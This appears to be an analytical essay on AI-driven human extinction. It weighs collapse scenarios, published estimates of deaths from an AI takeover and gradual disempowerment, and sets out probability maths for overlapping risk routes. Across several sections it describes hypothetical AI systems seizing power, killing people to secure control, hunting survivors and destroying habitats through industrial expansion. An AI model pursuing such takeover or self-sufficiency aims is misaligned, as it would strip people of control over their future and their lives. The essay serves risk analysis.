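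She doubts that people who can barely feed themselves could use weapons of mass destruction. A commenter replies that survivors might regain access to such weapons before they had rebuilt treaties, chains of command or law and order. The commenter adds that a less complete collapse might be more dangerous, because some groups would still have working weapons.

A civilisation that rebuilt its industry could eventually develop advanced AI again and face the same danger. The developers might be more careful if they knew what had happened the first time, but after a thousand years they might have only a garbled story. It is debatable whether this danger should count as part of the risk from collapse, since people would have faced it without a collapse too, and the collapse would mostly have postponed it.

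### What a collapse would do to the AI

Unlike an earthquake, an AI system that caused a collapse might still be running when survivors started to rebuild, though the collapse would affect the system too.

Its electricity would be in danger almost at once. Rodriguez notes that without staff, the power would fail within 4 to 24 hours in some places, although an especially robust plant such as the Hoover Dam could in theory run for several years. New chips would be even harder to get. Her example of a fragile industry is a chip manufacturer that makes each component in a different specialised factory, so losing one factory stops all production.

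The AI system might not need new chips, though, if the ones it had lasted until everyone was dead. The grace period would help it as well as the survivors, since there would be spare parts, vehicles and fuel left over and few people to use them. Petrol keeps for about five years and diesel for about ten.

The collapse would help an AI system that no longer needed people. Before the collapse, the system would face armies, governments and billions of people who could cut cables or bomb data centres. Afterwards it might face 800,000 people in scattered groups, most of them busy finding food and unable to warn each other. If its own power stations and factories had survived, it could keep building robots while its opponents ran out of ammunition. Even then, it would find people harder to locate, because the phones, cameras and official records that showed where they lived would no longer be much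 use.

A collapse could save the survivors from an AI system that cannot maintain itself but leave them helpless against one that can. The probability of extinction given a collapse would therefore rise as AI systems became better at maintaining themselves, even if nothing else changed.

Cotra argues that AI systems that need people have a reason to wait. If so, a deliberate collapse would be evidence that the system behind it didn't need them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of powerful AI systems could run without people, and that 20% of those would cause a collapse on purpose, compared with 2% of the others. About 53% of deliberate collapses would then come from systems that could run without people. An estimate for AI systems in general would therefore understate the chance that a system behind a deliberate collapse could do without us. A collapse caused by accident,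 or by a person using AI as a weapon, would provide no such evidence.

### Survivors with something hunting them

The main objection to the reassuring estimates is that their evidence comes from disasters in which nothing was trying to kill everyone. Rodriguez points out that natural disasters killed just under 0.2% of the world's population in 1931, their deadliest year in the last century. That is good evidence about droughts and floods, but it tells us very little about an adversary that notices where people have fled and goes after them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise argue that agency risk may overcome humanity's resilience more easily, because the attacker can anticipate survival plans and respond to them.

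Evidence from past recoveries has the same weakness. In Wiblin and Harris' interview, Rodriguez says trains were running again around two days after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed about a third of the population and destroyed or burned 90% of the buildings. But there were no further attacks to stop the repairs.

The colonisation of the Americas is a somewhat closer case. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous population, and the survivors often faced hostile invaders as well. Indigenous peoples survived on both continents, but no colonial power tried to find and kill everyone there, or had the means to.

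The earlier evidence still has some value despite this objection. If scattered groups can feed themselves indefinitely, an adversary can't simply wait for them to starve and has to reach all of them. A larger number of groups makes that less likely, just as it makes droughts less likely to kill everyone. If there are 800 groups and a search has a 99% chance of finding and killing each one, independently of the rest, the chance of killing them all is again only about 1 in 3,000.

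Unlike a drought, a machine that could keep running could search again for the groups it missed. If a second search were as good as the first and independent of it, each group would have a 99.99% chance of being killed in one of the two, and the chance of extinction would rise to about 92%. The searches wouldn't be fully independent, though, because a group that escaped the first by being well hidden would have a better than average chance of escaping the second.

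One commenter on Rodriguez's post thinks the cases she considers are even less likely to end in extinction than she believes. But the commenter expects most of the extinction risk from weapons of mass destruction to come from a future war with far larger arsenals, including billions of drones that hunt down survivors, even in bunkers.

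## Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone

Humanity could also die out without civilisation collapsing first. In an AI takeover, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. Whether people survived would then depend on those systems' goals and how they pursued them.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that an AI takeover, if it happened, would kill about 50% of living people in expectation and have around a 25% chance of causing human extinction. The 50% is an average over possible outcomes, so an equal chance of everyone or nobody dying would give the same figure.

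Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He also doubts that people should plan very differently if the chance of extinction after a takeover is 90% rather than 10%, since humans would lose control of their future either way.

Greenblatt's definition of extinction differs slightly from the strict one. He counts people as dead if the AI systems turn them into someone very different without their informed consent, or scan their brains and run them as software against their wishes. Extinction means that the takeover leaves every human dead in this sense within 300 years. He would therefore call it extinction if the systems rewired everybody's brain to approve of them, even though living members of *Homo sapiens* would remain. But he wouldn't use the term if everybody freely chose to live on as software, which would leave no living members of the species.

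People might die in the takeover, in the industrial expansion that follows, or because the AI systems want to kill or alter them.

### Deaths from the takeover itself

AI systems might kill people to make a takeover more likely to succeed, or to keep power afterwards. Greenblatt thinks this could kill most of humanity or almost nobody. Weaker systems might have to kill more people because they would be less confident of winning otherwise. Failed attempts could also be deadly. The more rogue systems there are, the more likely one of them would benefit from something like a pandemic. However, a system might find human allies useful for a while.

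Human coups, a loose precedent for an AI takeover, typically kill only a small fraction of a country's population. Greenblatt finds this a moderately persuasive reason to expect fewer deaths. Critics reply that coup leaders want people to rule over, but an AI system might not.

The Existential Risk Observatory pointed out in its reply to RAND that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The takeover itself would cause extinction only if the AI systems used a weapon that nobody could escape or regarded any surviving humans as a danger.

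Nate Soares argues in his forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* that AIs might see survivors as a danger because people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival. He thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them all. One commenter answers that an advanced AI society could easily provide several superintelligent guards for every person. Another points out that destroying people's technology would be enough, since survivors without it couldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. Most of them might die when the supply chains failed, but some would survive, so this would be a collapse rather than extinction.

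Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill 25% of people in expectation and have a 5% chance of killing everyone.

### Industrial expansion

Most of Greenblatt's 25% comes from what AI systems might do after taking over. They might expand their industry until the oceans boiled, strip the living world for energy and materials, or dismantle the planet. They could do any of this without aiming to kill people. Soares says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" if AI systems don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends.

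An AI might kill everyone without touching the Earth. In his post, Soares describes an AI that surrounds the Sun with energy collectors and leaves the planet to freeze. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies in a comment that it is much more plausible that rapid industrial growth would wreck the Earth's climate.

Industrial expansion could kill isolated communities without anyone looking for them, as in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of a machine economy. The industry would have to be able to run without human workers and keep growing until nowhere on Earth was habitable. People would also have to be unable to stop it, which a takeover would largely ensure, and the AI systems would have to lack a strong enough reason to build shelters for anyone.

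Greenblatt thinks everyone would die if the AI systems had no motive to keep people alive. A particular system might not want to expand quickly, for example because it disliked change. But if several systems shared power, a single one that wanted to expand quickly would be enough to cause everyone's death, unless the others fought it or agreed on a slower plan with it.

### Why a very small motive might be enough

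Greenblatt nevertheless puts the chance of extinction from expansion at only 15%, mainly because the AI systems would give up so little by keeping people alive. Their main loss would come from delay, since distant galaxies move permanently out of reach as the universe expands. He thinks sparing people would probably delay the systems' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, which would reduce the resources they could eventually obtain by well under a billionth. Keeping people only as software might reduce those resources by about a trillionth.

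An AI system might therefore keep humanity alive even if it were willing to spend only a billionth of its resources on doing so. It wouldn't necessarily preserve the Earth, since it could still boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. Such a weak motive would also do little to prevent killings during the takeover, when sparing people might make it fail.

Greenblatt suggests two reasons an AI might spare people. It might care about them a little because of how its preferences formed, or others might make sparing them worthwhile. These others could be aliens the AI meets later, or parties it never meets but cooperates with because it expects them to reason similarly and do the same, an arrangement called acausal trade. In a discussion of the notes, he tentatively gave 60% of the weight to trade with others and 40% to caring. Much of the reassurance therefore depends on aliens and on an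 unsettled branch of decision theory.

He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. That gives

0.85 × 0.80 = 68%,

or around 70%, for a small motive that exists and works. He also gives a 30% chance to a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the systems' resources, which lowers the 20% to perhaps 15% and raises the result to about 72%. The possibility that the systems don't want to expand quickly helps a little more. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including the 15% chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't explain why some people would survive in the other 10%.

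Greenblatt gives three reasons why a small motive might fail:

- *Impatience.* If a month's delay mattered far more to an AI system than a millionth of its resources, sparing people would no longer be cheap. He adds that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient system has less to gain from a distant future and more reason to accept a deal with humans.
- *A race between AIs.* Suppose two rival systems each double their factories every month. If one pauses for a month to build shelters, it ends up with half as many factories as the other. Both might prefer that people live, but neither can afford to pause unless they reach an agreement and keep it.
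- *Error.* An AI system might care slightly about people and never get round to saving them. Human organisations are bad at cheap, tiny priorities that have nothing to do with their main work. Greenblatt considers this plausible but unlikely for AI systems running a huge industrial expansion.

Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster hardly matters to AI systems as a whole, but it can give one of them a much larger share of resources. Making each system slightly kind would therefore do little to protect humans if the systems were at war.

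### An active wish to harm

AI systems might also have preferences about people that lead to their deaths. Humans are prominent in AI training data and tasks, so a system could end up with a specific goal that involves them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely because he expects that a system that reflected on such a goal would probably come to prefer something less specific than a particular fate for the people who happen to be alive. He also mentions that somebody might pay an AI system to harm people, or that the system might use people to make a threat.

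Such a wish would cause extinction only if it applied to everyone. A system that wanted to punish its developers or get rid of people who resisted it would have no reason to kill the rest. A system with strange preferences about people might also need to keep some alive to satisfy those preferences, which could be worse than death. Greenblatt guesses that active motives add perhaps an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction, which includes cases where people survive physically but he counts them as dead.

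### Adding up the parts

The chances of extinction from expansion, active motives and the takeover itself add up to

15% + 4% + 5% = 24%.

This sum is exact only if the three never overlap and all the figures apply to the same set of futures. If they were independent, some futures would contain more than one sufficient cause, and the total would be

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22.5%.

Greenblatt's 5% applies only to futures without extinction from expansion, so neither calculation quite matches what he wrote. The 5% contributes 0.85 × 5%, or 4.25 percentage points. If the 4% doesn't overlap with the rest, the total is 23.25%. Greenblatt rounds this to about 25%, which is reasonable given how rough the inputs are.

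He guesses that an average of 35% of people would die in the 75% of futures without extinction. Total expected deaths are then 25% + (0.75 × 35%), or about 51% of people, which he rounds to 50%. About half of these expected deaths occur in futures where some people survive.

His figures have changed. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he had given a 50% chance that AI systems would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that, if they did, they would kill everyone. Together these make extinction about 33% likely. He later edited the comment to lower the first figure to about 20%, so extinction could be no more likely than that.

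The estimate depends most on the 85% chance that AI systems would have a small motive to spare humans. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepts the argument's structure but gives at most a 10–15% chance that AI systems would care even a little. The commenter gives about a 1% chance that training would produce such a preference, because developers who came that close to making an AI care about humans would probably have prevented the takeover. On these numbers, there is at least an 85% chance that nothing would stop the AI systems from destroying the human habitat, and extinction would be very likely unless they had no interest in expanding.

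### The case that everyone dies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider survival far less likely than Greenblatt does. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They don't claim certainty. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend.

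Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that an AI could spare people by giving up very few resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he calculates that an AI system that enclosed the Sun would lose only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. That is within the range of a billionth to a trillionth that Christiano suggests for the extra resources an AI could get by killing humans. But Yudkowsky argues that the small size of the loss doesn't mean an AI would accept it, just as Bernard Arnault wouldn't send you $77.18, the same share of his $170 billion fortune, merely because he can afford to.

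Christiano replies that people do spend tiny shares of their resources on many things. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most societies would pay far more than that to preserve the environment, help aliens or avoid killing people they mostly don't care about. He adds that when so few resources are involved, even a tiny preference for people to die would matter more than the resources.

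The Arnault comparison counts against the idea that AI systems would spare us merely because they were rich. It is a less convincing argument that they wouldn't care at all. Most people who would refuse to give a stranger $77 still wouldn't kill the stranger for $77, because they object to killing. The real disagreement is about whether an AI system would have any such objection.

Soares thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about the civilisation that created it, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Christiano thinks preferences form messily, so there are many ways for an AI to end up caring slightly. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI would care a little, but not a chance as low as 10%.

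The behaviour of current AI systems doesn't settle whether a takeover would kill everyone. A commenter on Soares's post asks why language models that seem to care about people aren't significant evidence against his view. Soares answers that a model can predict what a caring person would say without caring itself. Even if it did care about something similar to what people value, he expects the two would diverge once the system was powerful enough to get exactly what it wanted.

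In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a little caring probably wouldn't help. An AI system's preferences would interact, so a slight wish to preserve humans might become a wish to preserve humans it had edited to suit its other preferences. They compare this with people who love nature but would happily edit out agonising parasites. An AI that wanted to give people what they want could also go wrong, either by granting every request, including one to destroy humanity, or by enforcing the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

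People survive in some of these futures. A society stuck with the values of the 2020s would be disempowered and perhaps miserable, but not extinct. The argument therefore gives more support to the claim that the future would be bad than to the claim that everyone would die. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the examples aren't predictions and that they don't expect an AI system to start down this path at all. But somebody who thinks an AI system is likely to care a little about people can accept everything they say about how that caring would be distorted and still expect some people to survive.

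One critic of Greenblatt's reasoning objects that an AI system that slightly valued the Earth might still prefer to have one more galaxy. The critic compares it to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means that the system is willing to give up a billionth of its resources, whatever else it could do with that billionth. He agreed that a system that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't spare anyone. His 85% therefore has to refer to a particular kind of caring, and it isn't enough to show that an AI system would prefer a world with humans if everything else were equal.

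Part of the dispute is about what counts as killing everyone. In the comments on his post, Soares says he isn't confident enough to rule out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. He finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he counts most such outcomes as death. Under the strict definition of extinction, people living in a zoo would count as surviving humans, but stored brain states wouldn't.

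### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin disagrees with the distribution of Greenblatt's estimate. He expects a superintelligence to kill either relatively few people or practically everyone. He gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%, and 29% that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction alive in zoo-like conditions.

These figures aren't conditional on a takeover, so the 29% isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 25%. The 29% also includes some futures with survivors. Levin says his view implies that if AI took over, about 89% of people would die in expectation, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

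Levin doesn't show how he got the 89%, but one can reproduce it by counting only the 29% and the 8% as takeovers. If practically everyone dies in the first group and an average of half of humanity dies in the second, the expected share of humanity killed in a takeover is (29 + 4) / 37, or about 89%. The chance of extinction or near-extinction given a takeover would then be 29 / 37, or about 78%. But this calculation assumes that every takeover kills many people. If AI systems could also take over while killing few people, both percentages would be lower.

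Levin's main argument is that people would fight back. If they saw that AI-run industry was about to boil the oceans, they would resist desperately, and either they would stop the AI systems in time or the systems would exterminate them to remove the threat. Billions could die as a side effect while the rest survived only if an AI system cared enough about people to disempower them without killing them, but not enough to avoid killing billions afterwards. Levin thinks that range is narrow.

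He also argues that deaths rise sharply once a society's protections fail. An army can shield civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and hospitals limit deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed. A superintelligence that could overcome such defences might soon have far more power than it needed to kill everyone. Finally, he thinks AI systems may act irrationally, because present systems that defy people often seem to be hallucinating or acting out a malicious persona. A system like that might set out to kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

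Levin's comparison with plane crashes is weaker. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. But passengers are all in one aircraft and hit the ground together, whereas people live on every continent. Rodriguez's work on collapse also suggests that the last few hundred thousand people could be much harder to kill than the first few billion.

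Levin's argument about resistance is stronger, but it doesn't rule out survivors. An AI system with a slight preference for preserving humanity could win the war, shelter ten thousand people and let the rest die. That would kill more than 99.99% of people without causing extinction. He counts this outcome together with extinction, which makes sense for estimating deaths but not for estimating the chance that the species survives.

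### Losing influence without violence

People could also lose control to AI without anyone seizing power, as in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Greenblatt excludes power that AI systems acquire by trading with people and mostly keeping their agreements, so many futures of this kind fall outside his 25%. Any extinction risk from them has to be added separately.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that even cruel states needed people's labour, so a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Harmful ideologies likewise died out if they destroyed the communities that believed in them. If machines could do the work, fight the wars and spread the ideas, an economy or an ideology could survive even if it ruined people.

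The pressures might also reinforce one another. People could use the state to protect their jobs and incomes, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend their growing wealth on influencing the state and public opinion. People can also stop training for a profession just because they expect AI to take it over, which makes AI more necessary.

Losing economic influence doesn't by itself make people poor. If the economy grew a thousandfold and humans' share of it fell to 1%, people would still have ten times their previous income. They would be in danger only if necessities became scarce or their prices rose faster than incomes. If the price of food rose a hundredfold because AI companies were outbidding farmers for land and energy, that income would buy a tenth as much food as before. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that firms might stop making some necessities, or stop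 maintaining the infrastructure people need to live, because other business paid better.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a similar path as a flowchart, in which AI becomes more capable and spreads widely, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. Since nobody intends the harm, the paper suggests that much of the protection would have to come from managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

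Poverty on this scale could kill billions, but it would cause extinction only if several other conditions also held. Governments would have to stop supporting people permanently. People who can't buy food would also have to be unable to grow it, even though many are already subsistence farmers. That would require AI industry to take or ruin practically all usable land and water, including land of little economic value. AI systems would also have to keep the economy running without human workers as people died. These conditions are much the same as those for extinction through industrial expansion after a takeover.

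The argument that keeping people alive would take few resources also applies to a gradual transition, but there may be no single decision-maker. After a takeover, one AI system might decide to spend a billionth of its resources on humans. In a gradual transition, competing firms and states may each be unwilling to spend resources that their rivals save, as in a race between AIs. But human governments would still exist for much of the transition and could tax all the firms at once. Everyone would die only if governments lost either the ability to do this or any interest in doing it.

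*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that people are unlikely to accept all this passively. It objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out organised resistance and other reactions that could slow or reverse it. People act on what they expect, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause an abrupt social upheaval, which the paper calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives.

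Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but say only that this isn't guaranteed. Resistance might keep people in charge, but it could also lead to a war or a collapse. The later it came, the less power people would have to make it succeed. They say that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction", but give no probability. They explain how people could lose influence in much more detail than how everyone would then die.

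## How dependence between routes changes the total

The overall probability of disaster depends partly on how far these routes overlap, so even reliable estimates for each route would not be enough to calculate it.

The main routes are only partially independent, because they share some causes but not others. A misuse disaster would be evidence that safeguards were weak, and weak safeguards also make a takeover more likely. But a takeover would still need an AI system with a reason to seize power.

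| Route | Causes it shares with other routes | Causes of its own |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Weak safeguards, racing developers | A highly capable AI system with a reason to seize power |
| Misuse | Weak safeguards, poor crisis response | Someone who wants to do enormous harm |
| War accelerated by AI | Racing states and developers, poor crisis response | A confrontation between nuclear-armed states |
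| Failure of shared infrastructure | Weak safeguards, poor crisis response | Essential services that rely on the same systems and lack backups |
| Gradual disempowerment | Racing companies and states | AI that makes human labour unnecessary |

One route can also make another more likely. For example, Sienicki and Sienicki note that organisational failures may give AI systems more access and that people may misuse systems that act autonomously. They treat the routes as neither mutually exclusive nor independent, but leave a placeholder where the formula for combining them would go. They describe AI-assisted AI research as a possible "risk amplifier". Faster progress could outpace safeguards against several routes at once, although the same research might improve those safeguards.

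### Limits on the total

The limits on a disjunctive model also apply to any two routes A and B, however they are related:

larger of P(A) and P(B) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B),

where the sum can't exceed 100%. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, credit the mathematician Maurice Fréchet with proving that these are the tightest possible limits when nothing is known about the dependence.

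Suppose two routes each have a probability of 10%. If they overlap completely, the total is 10%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, and if they exclude each other, it is 20%. Independent routes with such low probabilities would coincide only 1% of the time, so ruling out coincidences adds one percentage point to the independent total, whereas complete overlap subtracts nine.

Often people know only that the shared causes raise or lower the probability of both routes together. Ferson and colleagues' limits for positive dependence then put the total between 10% and 19%. The upper limit is the total under independence, so assuming independence may overestimate the total, but by less than a factor of two.

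### A common cause

To see where in that range the total might fall, suppose there is a 20% chance that safeguards are weak. If they are, each route has a 40% chance of leading to disaster. Otherwise, each has a 2.5% chance. Apart from this common cause, the routes are independent. Each still has an overall probability of 10%, because

0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 2.5% = 10%.

If safeguards are weak, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. If they aren't, it is 1 − 0.975 × 0.975, or about 4.9%. The total is therefore

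0.20 × 64% + 0.80 × 4.94% = 16.75%.

| Relationship between two 10% events | At least one happens | Both happen |
|---|---|---|
| Complete overlap | 10% | 10% |
| Common cause | 16.75% | 3.25% |
| Independence | 19% | 1% |
| Mutual exclusion | 20% | 0% |

About three-quarters of the 16.75% comes from the fifth of futures in which safeguards are weak. Finding out whether safeguards are weak would therefore change the estimate much more than correcting the assumption of independence. The total would rise to 64% if they are weak and fall to 4.9% if they are not, whereas the correction only lowers it from 19% to 16.75%.

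The common cause can also be a fact that nobody knows yet. Suppose AI systems are either fairly easy or very hard to align. If they are very hard to align, a takeover is more likely whichever company builds the first dangerous system. Anyone unsure which is true should treat takeovers by different companies' systems as dependent, even if the companies never influence each other.

### When every condition has to hold

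Dependence has the opposite effect within a route. Suppose the two 10% events are both conditions for a single route, rather than alternative routes. The chance that both hold is 1% if they are independent and 3.25% with the common cause.

Correlation lowers the chance that at least one route leads to catastrophe and raises the chance that all the conditions of a given route hold. Both effects occur because failures cluster in the same futures, so fewer futures contain any failure and more contain several.

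Dependence can matter much more for conditions than for routes. The chance that two conditions both hold can be as high as the smaller of their probabilities and as low as P(A) + P(B) − 1, or zero if that is negative. For five conditions with a probability of 80% each, independence gives 33%, but the true figure could be anything from zero to 80%. The multiplication rule therefore needs the probability of each condition given that the earlier ones hold.

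This matters more for extinction, which generally needs more conditions than collapse. The table below uses the same common cause as before and the same overall probability of 10% for each condition.

| Conditions required | All hold if independent | All hold with the common cause | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 3.25% | About 3 times |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.28% | About 13 times |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.2% | About 205 times |

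Suppose collapse needs the first two conditions and extinction through collapse needs all five. If the conditions were independent, one collapse in a thousand would end in extinction, but with the common cause, about one in sixteen would. The share is higher because, given a collapse, the probability that safeguards had been weak is about 98%, and when they are weak, each of the other three conditions has a 40% chance of holding.

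This example exaggerates the effect if weak safeguards don't make every condition more likely. Whether robots can keep a power station running, for instance, depends largely on engineering. If only the first two conditions shared the cause and the other three were independent of everything else, the chance of all five would be about 0.003%, roughly three times the independent figure rather than 205 times.

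Some conditions also make others less likely. A collapse that stops electricity and chip production makes it less likely that an AI system can keep running and pursue survivors. An estimate that treats these conditions as independent would then be too high. Multiplying the probabilities on a long list and raising the result to allow for correlation is therefore a mistake unless the estimator has asked which conditions go together and why.

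Correlation can also make disasters more dangerous, even as it lowers the chance that any occur. In the example, it raises the chance of two disasters from 1% to 3.25%. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors warned that two global catastrophes in short succession might cause extinction when neither would alone. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) work out when more correlation between two risks makes a situation more catastrophic. They extend an older result that assumed independent risks, which they say limits its relevance to real catastrophes.

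### Common causes in engineering

Engineers often analyse similar problems in power stations and aircraft with a fault tree, which starts from a system failure and works backwards through "and" and "or" conditions to the component failures that can cause it. The minimal sets described earlier come from this method, where engineers call them minimal cut sets.

A system with three backups looks very safe if all three must fail independently. But a single fire can make the system fail if it destroys every component in a minimal cut set, which is a group of components whose joint failure is just enough to cause system failure. Ferson and colleagues list vibration, contamination, flooding and a shared manufacturing history as other common causes, and report that in practice common-cause failures can often dominate random hardware failures.

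Engineers usually estimate the effect of common causes with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from events disabling the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default common-cause model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures disable both. The pumps then fail together about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they were independent.

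How often two components fail together doesn't determine how often five will. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares models that agree on how often each pair of components fails together but differ for larger groups.

The difference can be large for the five conditions above. If each condition stays at 10% and each pair at 3.25%, but a single event that makes all five conditions hold at once replaces weak safeguards, that event must have a probability of about 2.7%. Each condition must also have a 7.5% chance of holding without the event. The chance that all five hold is then about 2.7%, thirteen times the 0.2% in the table.

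Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) covers fault trees and minimal cut sets. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also covers Bayesian networks, which represent probabilistic relationships among variables. The weak-safeguards example is a Bayesian network with one cause and two effects.

Finding numbers for such models is much harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values of key parameters are in dispute. Engineers can estimate a beta factor from records of pump failures, but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes.

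Some evidence of dependence comes from smaller failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of programs that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent programs.

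An earlier experiment by Knight and Leveson found the same pattern in programs written by people, who tend to make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. These are coding errors, so they can't be used to estimate a beta factor for a takeover. But they are a good reason to doubt that one AI model will reliably catch another's mistakes just because different companies made the two models.

### When one disaster prevents another

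Unlike in the examples so far, one disaster might prevent another. A collapse might wreck the chip factories and data centres, so that nobody ever builds the AI system that would have killed everyone. Collapse and extinction would then be competing risks, meaning that one prevents or delays the other by happening first.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a collapse that comes first and halts AI for good, and that its survivors never die out. There is also an independent extinction route that would have a 10% probability without the collapse. Collapse comes first in a tenth of the futures where AI would have killed everyone, so the probability of extinction falls to

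0.90 × 10% = 9%.

The total is 10% + 9% = 19%, the same as for independent routes. In the 1% of futures where both disasters would have happened, only the collapse now happens.

If a new safeguard prevented every collapse but did nothing about the extinction route, the total probability would fall from 19% to 10%. The probability of extinction would rise from 9% to 10%, because some of the people who escaped the collapse would then face the AI system.

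The increase is larger if collapse and extinction share a cause. In the weak-safeguards example, both disasters would have happened in 3.25% of futures, so the probability of extinction is 6.75% if collapse comes first. Preventing every collapse would raise that to 10%, because many of the futures rescued from collapse would still have weak safeguards. The next table compares partial measures. The first two each halve the probability of one route, whether or not safeguards are weak.

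| Measure | Collapse | Extinction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6.75% | 16.75% |
| Halve the chance of the collapse route | 5% | 8.4% | 13.4% |
| Halve the chance of the extinction route | 10% | 3.4% | 13.4% |
| Halve the chance that safeguards are weak | 6.25% | 4.6% | 10.8% |

Only the measure aimed at the common cause lowers both probabilities. It also gives the lowest total, though halving the chance of the extinction route lowers the chance of extinction more. The table leaves out how difficult each measure would be, and halving the chance of weak safeguards may be much harder than halving the chance of one route.

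A collapse could kill billions of people, so none of this is a good reason to welcome one. Even if extinction were the only concern, preventing a collapse would increase the risk only if the chance of its survivors dying out were lower than the chance of extinction by the AI route without a collapse. The break-even chance of the survivors dying out is 10% in the independent example and 32.5% in the weak-safeguards example. The second figure is higher because futures that would have contained a collapse are usually ones in which AI is more dangerous.

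How much the total matters also depends on whether the collapse would be permanent. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* defines the term as the cumulative risk of an existential catastrophe. It explains that people can compare such risks by probability alone because they usually assume the catastrophes are about equally bad. On that assumption, preventing permanent collapses is clearly an improvement, since it reduces the total from 19% to 10%. If the collapses were recoverable, they would not be existential catastrophes, and preventing them in the same example would raise existential risk from 9% to 10%. But the 9% would probably be too low, because people who recovered would be especially likely to develop AI again.

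A smaller accident can have a similar effect without damaging any chip factories. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Since the city survives, nobody halts AI development. In 2040, a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

They suggest that safety advocates should also prepare to use accidents and near misses to win support for restrictions, though an accident could also leave institutions less able to act, as Sotala warned. They don't conclude that people should allow accidents. Preventing one avoids the harm it would have done and might hardly change the chance of a ban.

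### Choosing safeguards

Eliminating a route prevents disaster only in futures where no other route would have caused one. For two routes of 10% each, eliminating one reduces the total by ten percentage points if they exclude each other, nine if they are independent, 6.75 if they share the common cause and none if they overlap completely. These figures assume that neither disaster prevents the other.

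People seem to find such problems difficult even when the risks are independent. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three such risks. Overall survival is the product of the three survival chances, so a given increase in one of them raises overall survival more when that chance is low. For example, raising one survival chance from 4% to 9% helps more than raising another from 40% to 80%, because 9% × 40% is more than 4% × 80%. The participants divided the money too evenly, giving too little to the risks with the lowest chances of survival.

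This makes little difference if every risk is small. In a forum discussion, Elga agrees that the effect is modest when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. Someone who thinks each AI route has a probability of a few per cent can therefore compare measures mostly by how many percentage points of risk each would remove, provided the routes don't overlap heavily.

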